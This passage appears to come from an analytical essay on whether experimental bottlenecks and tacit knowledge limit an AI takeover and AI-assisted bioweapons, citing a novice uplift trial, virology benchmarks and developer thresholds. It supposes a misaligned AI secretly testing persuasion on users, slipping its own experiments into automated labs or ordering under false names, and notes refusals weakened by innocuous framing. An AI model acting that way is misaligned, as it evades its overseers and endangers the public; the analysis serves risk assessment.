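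*That Alien Message* argues that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of the evidence he had. It claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. Ball describes this as inferring the theory, but the essay claims only that relativity would be one hypothesis under consideration, perhaps ranked behind Newton's theory of gravity.

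Yudkowsky accepts the mathematical limit that one bit of evidence can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. This limit still allows a lot to be learned from little data. Twenty well-chosen bits could pick out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones, and a single webcam frame contains millions of bits.

Most of those bits are irrelevant to the question, however. Yudkowsky notes that one cannot learn about a quantity from a bit that is uncorrelated with it, and this is a serious problem for his own example. Near the Earth's surface, the predictions of relativity and Newton's theory differ by roughly one part in a billion. Over a one-metre fall, the difference is about a nanometre, while one pixel of a webcam image might cover a millimetre, so the frames would look the same under either theory. Newton's theory is also simpler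 to write down, so a preference for simple theories would not favour relativity either. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), written by a computational physicist, calls the passage "wrong, or at least misleading".

The weaker claim may still be true, since a mind can think of a theory without having evidence for it. But an AI trying to build something that works only if relativity is correct would have to find out whether it is, and it could not learn this from the apple.

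The story also relies on experiments more than its moral suggests. The humans learn much of what they need from papers about experiments the aliens have already done. They then design their tiny machines by simulation, and the machines work the first time anyone mixes the vials. In terms of the arithmetic above, Yudkowsky assumes that enough thought reduces the number of rounds to one. That would require simulations to be accurate enough, and he does not argue in the story that they can be.

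### What the laws of physics leave out

A more general argument for expecting few rounds of experiments is that physicists already know the laws that govern ordinary matter and can write them as short equations. In principle, an AI could use these to calculate how a new material or machine would behave, and experiments would only save computing power.

In quantum mechanics, a full description of *n* particles that can each be in two states may require 2^*n* numbers. For 300 particles, that is about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Scientists therefore use approximations, which often work very well. A better mind might find better ones. But an approximation can fail without warning, and the usual way to find out is to compare it with an experiment.

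The laws of physics are also the same whether or not a raw material contains an impurity, so the makers of Fogbank could not have worked out from theory what their supplier had delivered in the 1980s; somebody had to measure it. Most facts about living things have to be measured too, because they depend on the accidents of evolution as well as on physics.

People who expect a superintelligence to need few experiments can accept all this and still reply that the amount of data humans need is a poor guide to how much a better mind would need. This seems right, because people differ a lot in how much they can learn from the same evidence. But it only shows that a superintelligence could need fewer rounds of experiments than we do, and gives no reason to expect a hundredth as many rather than half.

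### When the data do not exist yet

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that real-world conditions will keep limiting the speed of every stage between the invention of an AI method and its widespread use. In their example, AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human within hours. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but took more than two decades because each improvement had to be tried on real roads and safety concerns limited how quickly companies could expand the trials. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever AI has to learn about people and organisations, for example by testing drugs or economic policies, because societies will not let developers experiment on them freely.

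*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after 10 or 20 hours. If there is a limit to how quickly anyone can learn to drive, self-driving cars were nowhere near it. The group thinks the cars took so long because AI learns inefficiently from data, and sees no reason for future systems to stop improving at the human level.

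The comparison makes teenagers look like faster learners than they are, because they have spent 16 years or more learning how objects and people move before they start driving. But an AI could also start with a lot of relevant experience. The reply is persuasive about the number of trials but less so about their length. A driver who learns more from each hour needs fewer hours, but an AI that learns more from each drug trial must still wait several years to find out whether patients survive that long.

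People also restrict experiments, and a misaligned AI might ignore those restrictions. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could try different arguments on them without permission and see which worked. These experiments are cheap, quick and hard to notice, so they may not face the delays that affect drugs and chips.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that in many areas, chance accounts for most of the errors skilled people make, and that people already perform close to the best possible level. They predict, for example, that AI will not forecast elections meaningfully better than trained humans, especially teams using simple software. The AI researcher François Chollet has suggested something similar about intelligence in general. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which matters less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere, though he agrees that machines will have much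 greater speed and memory.

If they are right, a better mind would save few rounds, because people already learn most of what can be learned from each one. This is more plausible for elections than for factories. When a chip fails, the cause is usually physical and will make more chips fail until somebody finds it. Engineers often miss such causes for months, so they can't be learning everything they could from their data.

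Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most valuable tasks, AI has no data to learn from. The internet contains a great deal of advice about raising money for a company or negotiating with a militia, but almost no step-by-step records of people doing either. Reed compares training an AI on such advice to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He argues that learning 100 times as much from each example would not help an AI if there were no examples.

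Reed doubts that simulations could fill the gap. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. An AI that improved itself inside a data centre would have only its own tests to go by, and might get better at the tests without getting better at the task. This already happens in programming. Reed notes that the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading in SWE-bench, a set of programming problems. He adds that some market data do not exist until people have been offered a product and have decided whether to buy it. This is close to Hayek's argument, except that Hayek's shipper already knew about the empty hold, while Reed's customers may not know what they want until they see it.

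Reed admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess, and it is probably too strong. People sometimes succeed in their first negotiation with a militia because they have negotiated over other things. Reed's example is Twilight Imperium, a complicated board game for which he prepares for weeks before his plans collapse almost at once. But somebody wins each game, presumably without having foreseen how it would go. In a struggle for power, an AI's human opponents would also have no records of anything quite like it. They would have the advantage of long experience with other people, but the AI might have read about far more conflicts.

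Reed's argument also applies only for a limited time, because he expects superintelligence to come from deploying AI throughout the economy and collecting data on the results. Companies are already doing this because it is profitable. Until superintelligence arrives, he thinks, organisations that hold detailed records of real work have more power than they realise. TSMC is an obvious example, and it would give up some of that power if it shared its records with an AI developer.

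### Thousands of experiments at once

Ball himself wants to speed up experiments. He has long argued for automated laboratories that could run thousands of them in parallel, and he has written the idea into public policy. He reasons that AI will produce many more good predictions, which are worth little unless somebody can test them on a massive scale. But these laboratories would shorten the delay that his case against a takeover partly depends on.

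How much time running experiments in parallel would save depends on whether each experiment has to build on the one before. Suppose engineers want to find the highest of 1,000 temperatures that a material can survive. Testing one at a time, they can start in the middle and halve the range with each test, which takes ten rounds. With 31 tests in each round they need two rounds, and with 999 they need one, but each round takes as long as before.

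Parallel testing is much less effective when many settings interact. In the etching contest, a random recipe had about three chances in 100,000 of working. To have a 95% chance of finding a good one in a single round, an automated laboratory would need to try about 100,000 random recipes, which would cost roughly $100 million at the contest's prices. The best engineer, who could learn from each batch before choosing the next, spent $105,000. But within the narrower limits the engineer worked out in the early trials, about 1,100 random recipes would have been enough, for around $1.1 million. Thousands of parallel experiments can replace many rounds if somebody has already narrowed the search, and a better mind might narrow it with fewer trials.

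Some experiments are also much easier to run in parallel than others. A laboratory can put hundreds of small chemical reactions on one plate. A chip factory can process many wafers at once, but they all need the same expensive machines, and every test wafer takes the place of one the company could have sold. Running 100 times as many full-scale trials would require something like 100 times the capacity, so an AI would again face Ball's first obstacle, capital.

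Ball could answer that automated laboratories have owners, who would notice if an AI used them to prepare a takeover. But with thousands of experiments running in parallel, the staff would have little time to work out what each one was for, and an AI that designed experiments as its normal job could slip in a few of its own. The owners would need to check the AI's requests before the machines carried them out, perhaps with software that flagged unusual ones.

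Such checks would suit the approach recommended in Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which argues that many limits on the power of AI systems already lie outside the systems, and that they should lie there so that they still hold if AI begins to improve itself. An experiment that needs materials, machines and somebody's permission is one place to set such a limit. The limit would be weaker in a laboratory that accepted any order from a paying customer, because an AI could place the order under someone else's name.

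## Whether know-how still holds back biological weapons

Ball accepts that biological attacks by small groups are a danger, and his argument against a takeover does not cover them. But scholars of weapons programmes have long argued that a lack of tacit knowledge holds such groups back, and researchers have recently tested in a laboratory how much AI helps novices.

### Weapons programmes that disappointed

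The fullest historical case that know-how holds back biological weapons is *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation at George Mason University. She interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and concluded that lack of access to specialised knowledge is the greatest barrier to making these weapons. Living organisms are sensitive to their surroundings and to how people handle them, so a procedure that works in one laboratory may fail in another.

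Ouagrham-Gormley's argument draws on five programmes: those of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The review *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015) explains that she disputes the usual assumption that the hardest stage comes early, when a group has to acquire what it needs. She thinks much depends on whether the people involved can then work together and learn from one another. Her 2012 article, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, adds that secrecy makes this harder, because a programme that has to hide must limit who talks to whom.

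The Soviet Union had the largest known biological weapons programme, which secretly employed tens of thousands of people after the country signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Ouagrham-Gormley's chapter on it, "Failed Integration", describes how scientists, factories and military users worked apart, often without knowing what the others were doing, so nobody could easily combine the knowledge distributed among them.

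Whether the Soviet biological weapons programme failed depends on its goal. It gave Soviet leaders less than they had paid for, but an accidental release from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed more than 60 people. A group that only wanted to kill would not need a dependable arsenal, whether of biological weapons or crude nuclear bombs.

Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with scientific training. Its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. In 1995 the cult released nerve gas on three commuter rail lines in Tokyo, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that several people who work on biological risks mention Aum as the kind of group AI might help. The cult's record suggests that it found biological weapons harder than chemical ones, and that failing with one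 weapon did not make it give up on mass murder.

Kathleen Vogel, another scholar of biological weapons, has made the related argument that American threat analysts have paid too much attention to materials and published science, and too little to the skills and working relationships that make the science usable. She and Ouagrham-Gormley have written together, so their agreement is not entirely independent.

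Five programmes are very few to generalise from. Suppose all five count as failures, and each was an independent attempt with the same chance of success. Even if that chance were 45%, all five would fail about one time in 20 (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). The evidence would therefore be compatible with a barrier that stopped only 55% of attempts. The five also differed so much in size and purpose that they can hardly be treated as repeated trials.

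A further problem is that bad management can be corrected, and a better-organised group might avoid the mistakes of the Soviet ministries or a paranoid cult. *Book review*, a favourable account of Ouagrham-Gormley's work, says her analysis of why programmes failed would be "awkwardly useful reading" for anyone trying to get researchers to solve problems together.

Ouagrham-Gormley's point about secrecy is a good reply to this. A terrorist group cannot simply choose to be well organised, because the openness that helps scientists learn would also expose the group to informers. But AI may ease this dilemma, because a member who is stuck can ask a chatbot instead of a colleague, and the group can stay small. A company that runs the chatbot might notice the conversation in its records, but it would have no record if the group ran a model on its own computers.

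In 2024 Ouagrham-Gormley still thought that AI would not remove the know-how barrier to biological weapons. According to George Mason University (2024), her view is that new tools create new problems, which take new kinds of expertise to solve. This has often been true of laboratory equipment, but it is less obviously true of AI, which can also answer questions about how to use it.

### What novices managed in eight weeks

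The best experimental evidence comes from a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, tried to learn the kinds of skill needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

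The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. Another 77 could also use the strongest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. Everyone had safety training and a short course on using language models, but nobody taught them the laboratory work. They received goals without instructions and had to pick suitable materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

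The main measure was whether someone completed three core tasks, which were to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. Few people did:

| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and expert forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| What happened | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

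In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the forecasters included 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. These experts expected AI to more than double novices' success rate, and they overestimated how well novices would do without it.

With so few successes, the difference between the groups means very little. If two more people with language models had finished, that group would have been ahead, at 7.8%. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with this base rate would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The ratio between the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have considerably reduced a novice's chances, made no difference, or more than doubled them.

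The researchers then combined the evidence from all five tasks in the trial, which also included measuring liquids and measuring genetic material. They had not planned this analysis before the trial. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under their statistical model, there is an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little. This is some evidence of "uplift", the improvement people get from AI help, but not nearly enough to establish it.

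The upper end of the interval makes an average improvement of, say, five times on such tasks unlikely, at least for untrained people using 2025 models. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes that the trial gives some confidence that there was no large effect. A modest effect could still matter for security. If many people tried to build a weapon, raising each one's chance of success from 6% to 9% would increase the number of successes by half.

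AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. About 69% of participants with language models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger (80% against 63%) and statistically significant. But that comparison can be misleading because it leaves out people who dropped out, and they may have differed between the two groups.

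The 55% is higher than the barrier view would predict. Keeping cells alive takes clean technique and the ability to tell whether the cells look healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the novices learned it from the internet, and five of them completed the whole core sequence without AI or a teacher. But the novices worked in a laboratory that was already equipped and stocked, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from beginning to end. An attacker would have to obtain the materials and set up the laboratory without attracting attention.

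The novices' opinions suggest where text falls short. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Over the eight weeks, people using AI became less confident that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Watching someone carry out a procedure may convey what written instructions leave out, much as a visit did for the builders of the TEA laser. But because a video is recorded, an attacker can learn from it without meeting anyone.

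### Knowing the answer and doing the work

Experts had expected more from AI partly because language models did so well on tests. The most relevant is the Virology Capabilities Test, introduced in 2025 by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent biological catastrophes. Its questions are about practical problems in virology laboratories, often include photographs, and cover things that virologists know but seldom write down. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on average on questions in their own specialities.

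OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists in early 2025, according to METR (2026). A version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested in April 2026 scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar human average of 21.1% for the questions that don't need images, so the experts' low scores are not just due to difficult photographs.

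These percentages understate the experts' knowledge, because an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no wrong one. Suppose each question has five statements and a respondent has the same chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others. A score of 22% then corresponds to judging about 74% of the statements correctly, and 52% to about 88%. On these assumptions, GPT-5.5 is still clearly ahead, but by about 14 percentage points instead of 30.

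The test also covers only part of what people mean by tacit knowledge. Writing it meant putting each problem into words and deciding in advance which answers were right, so it mostly covers relational knowledge in Collins's sense. A model that does well has learned a great deal of this knowledge. The score does not measure manual skill, and *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the test as a measure of knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

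Someone answering a test question has several other advantages over a novice at a laboratory bench. The person who wrote the question has already noticed that something went wrong, described it in technical language and left out most of what is irrelevant. The novice may see only that a dish looks slightly cloudy and not know whether this matters. If the AI gives a wrong answer, an expert may recognise it, whereas the novice may spend a week acting on it. Even a novice who understands what to do may do it clumsily.

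Language models can help novices with the part of the problem that comes before lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. Yet the models often did better alone than with a novice, apparently because novices lost some of the models' accuracy by asking badly or changing good answers.

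The 4.16 and the laboratory trial's 1.4 show that a large advantage in answering questions can coexist with a small or uncertain one in the laboratory, as Ho and Berg had warned before the trial. The two figures measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much tacit knowledge protects us. Ho and Berg also thought that sceptics may overstate the importance of manual skill, because expert virologists don't seem to consider it much more important than other obstacles.

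### When the advice was wrong

A reanalysis of the trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), gives another reason why AI helped so little. Researchers from SecureBio and the research institute RAND went through the novices' notebooks and conversations with language models, concentrating on the DNA task. In this task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied collection before doing any work by hand. A language model could in principle make this choice from the sequences alone.

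Of the 77 people with language models, 60 asked for materials, and the original records counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. According to the notebooks, many had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made a final attempt with both the right pieces and a suitable method. Because only 12 eventually completed the task, the original count had made it look as though people knew what to do but lacked the skill to do it.

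| Measure of success at the hands-on stage | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counting everyone who had requested the right pieces | 12 of 56 | 21% |
| Counting only those whose final plan could have worked | 12 of 29 | 41% |

So more than half of the 60 had gone wrong before manual skill could decide the result, and the transcripts show that the models had often given them bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly written questions better. They expect a new trial to find more uplift.

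The 41% success rate may overstate how well the others would have done with better advice. People who chose the right pieces were perhaps also more careful in the physical work, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the rest would have failed anyway. Even at 41%, most people with a workable plan did not complete the task. The reanalysis shifts part of the blame from missing tacit knowledge to the models' mistakes, but missing tacit knowledge still accounts for a substantial part.

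Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so the prediction of greater uplift remains untested. It is hard to run such trials fast enough to keep up with new models. According to METR's account, written by one of the trial's researchers, four new leading models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR recommends running one every six months, and suggests that the low success rate without AI will make it easier to interpret a future improvement of, for example, 15 percentage points.

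### How much can be put into words

The strongest challenge to the historical case is a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025). Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. In an earlier version, they wrote that these assessments "mistakenly assume" that developing biological weapons requires it. In their view, people can describe most of what makes a technical project succeed, and a language model can pass it on.

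They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to make an explosive, and past efforts to write down how to produce dangerous viruses. They also questioned three models from 2024, including ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus from commercially available DNA.

The Norwegian's success is good evidence that a determined person working alone can learn more from documents than many experts expect. It is weaker evidence about biology, because he worked with explosives and Ouagrham-Gormley's argument depends on the unpredictability of living things. He is also known because he succeeded, while most people who try something similar and fail attract much less attention. The history of tacit knowledge has the opposite bias, because the difficult cases get written up.

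Brent is an experienced molecular biologist, so in the conversations he would know what to ask and could recognise a good answer. The novices in Active Site's trial had newer models and still received bad advice about a step that required no manual skill. The two findings are compatible if the quality of a model's help depends heavily on who is asking. In that case, Brent and McKelvey have shown that the information was available in 2024, but not that somebody without training could get it and use it.

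Better models could narrow this difference even if no one's laboratory skills improved. A model that asks for missing details, or points out a mistake visible in a photograph, would make up for some of what a novice does not know to mention. Hong and colleagues note that 40% of the people with language models never uploaded a picture, but found no sign that those who uploaded more pictures, or used the models more, did better at growing cells.

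Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak take a position between RAND's and Ouagrham-Gormley's in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (SecureBio, 2026). They agree that expert judgement is a real barrier, since learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. But they think people wrongly lump it together with basic techniques, which a novice can learn in days with supervision or weeks without. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only those techniques.

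As evidence, they cite the 131,500 degrees that American universities awarded in biological and biomedical subjects in 2022, and the 7,500 students who take part each year in iGEM, a competition to engineer organisms. These figures show that many people can learn laboratory skills, but not that they can learn them alone, because nearly all of these students had teachers and someone to keep them from repeating mistakes. The trial is more relevant here, and its results partly support Jia and colleagues. Over half of the novices learned to grow cells unaided, but fewer than one in ten could complete the whole core sequence.

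Outsiders cannot easily check the claim that basic skills are enough for a dangerous result, because a convincing demonstration would itself be dangerous to publish. Yet the strength of the know-how barrier depends mostly on whether that claim is true. If the easiest attack requires expert judgement, the barrier may stop novices for some time, at least until AI can supply that judgement reliably. If basic skills are enough, an attacker mostly needs patience and access to a laboratory, and many people already have both.

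### What developers assume

AI companies have to decide how to treat their models before anyone settles whether know-how still holds back biological weapons. Anthropic uses two thresholds. According to the summary *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that someone has made before and that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons.

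In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model too and released it with the same protections. Treating a model as CB-1 is a precaution and does not mean that Anthropic has seen a novice build a weapon with the model's help. The company first adopted stronger protections in 2025 for Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training build such weapons. Ho and Berg thought this decision was largely justified, although they found no strong evidence that the model could give such help.

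Claude Opus 4 was one of the models available in Active Site's trial, with its filters off, and many of the novices had roughly the background that CB-1 describes. The disappointing result does not make Anthropic's precaution a mistake, because the trial could not exclude a doubling of the odds, and a company deciding whether to release a model has to consider its most capable users as well as the average one. But the CB-1 label is not proof that the know-how barrier has fallen, though people sometimes cite it as such. Anthropic itself said that Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons, and that this was uncertain.

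Anthropic's threshold for new weapons has become harder to interpret. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the older wording concerned models that help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. Read literally, though, the new wording would leave a model below the threshold even if it saved an expert team years of work, as long as the team still needed one specialist of its own.

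The filters matter more if know-how protects less than it used to. They block suspicious questions, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also vet the people to whom they give access to advanced biological capabilities. But SecureBio found that although GPT-5.5 usually refused dangerous requests, a harmless-sounding explanation sometimes weakened the refusal. The Irish Times cites University of Cambridge research showing that Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, used several companies' chatbots for purposes that included designing explosive devices, which the companies' rules prohibit. This shows that armed groups are willing to ask chatbots for help with weapons, but it isn't evidence that any of them has made progress towards a biological weapon.

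Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, published in October 2026, found no public evidence of an AI agent acting on its own to start a weapons project, obtain biological materials for one or run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous organism. An agent would still need a person to do the physical work, or an automated laboratory that accepted its orders. It would face a much lower barrier if it recruited a trained biologist than if it had to guide a novice.

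The same is true of a human group, for which the evidence is thinnest. SecureBio judged that GPT-5.5's refusals probably limit how much it helps novices, but that it might help experienced people identify where their research is likely to get stuck and choose what to try next. Those people already know how to work in a laboratory, so manual skill is not what limits them. METR wants researchers to begin designing trials with expert teams, but expects these trials to be much harder than the one with novices, because experts are harder to recruit and there is no agreed way to score success at something new.
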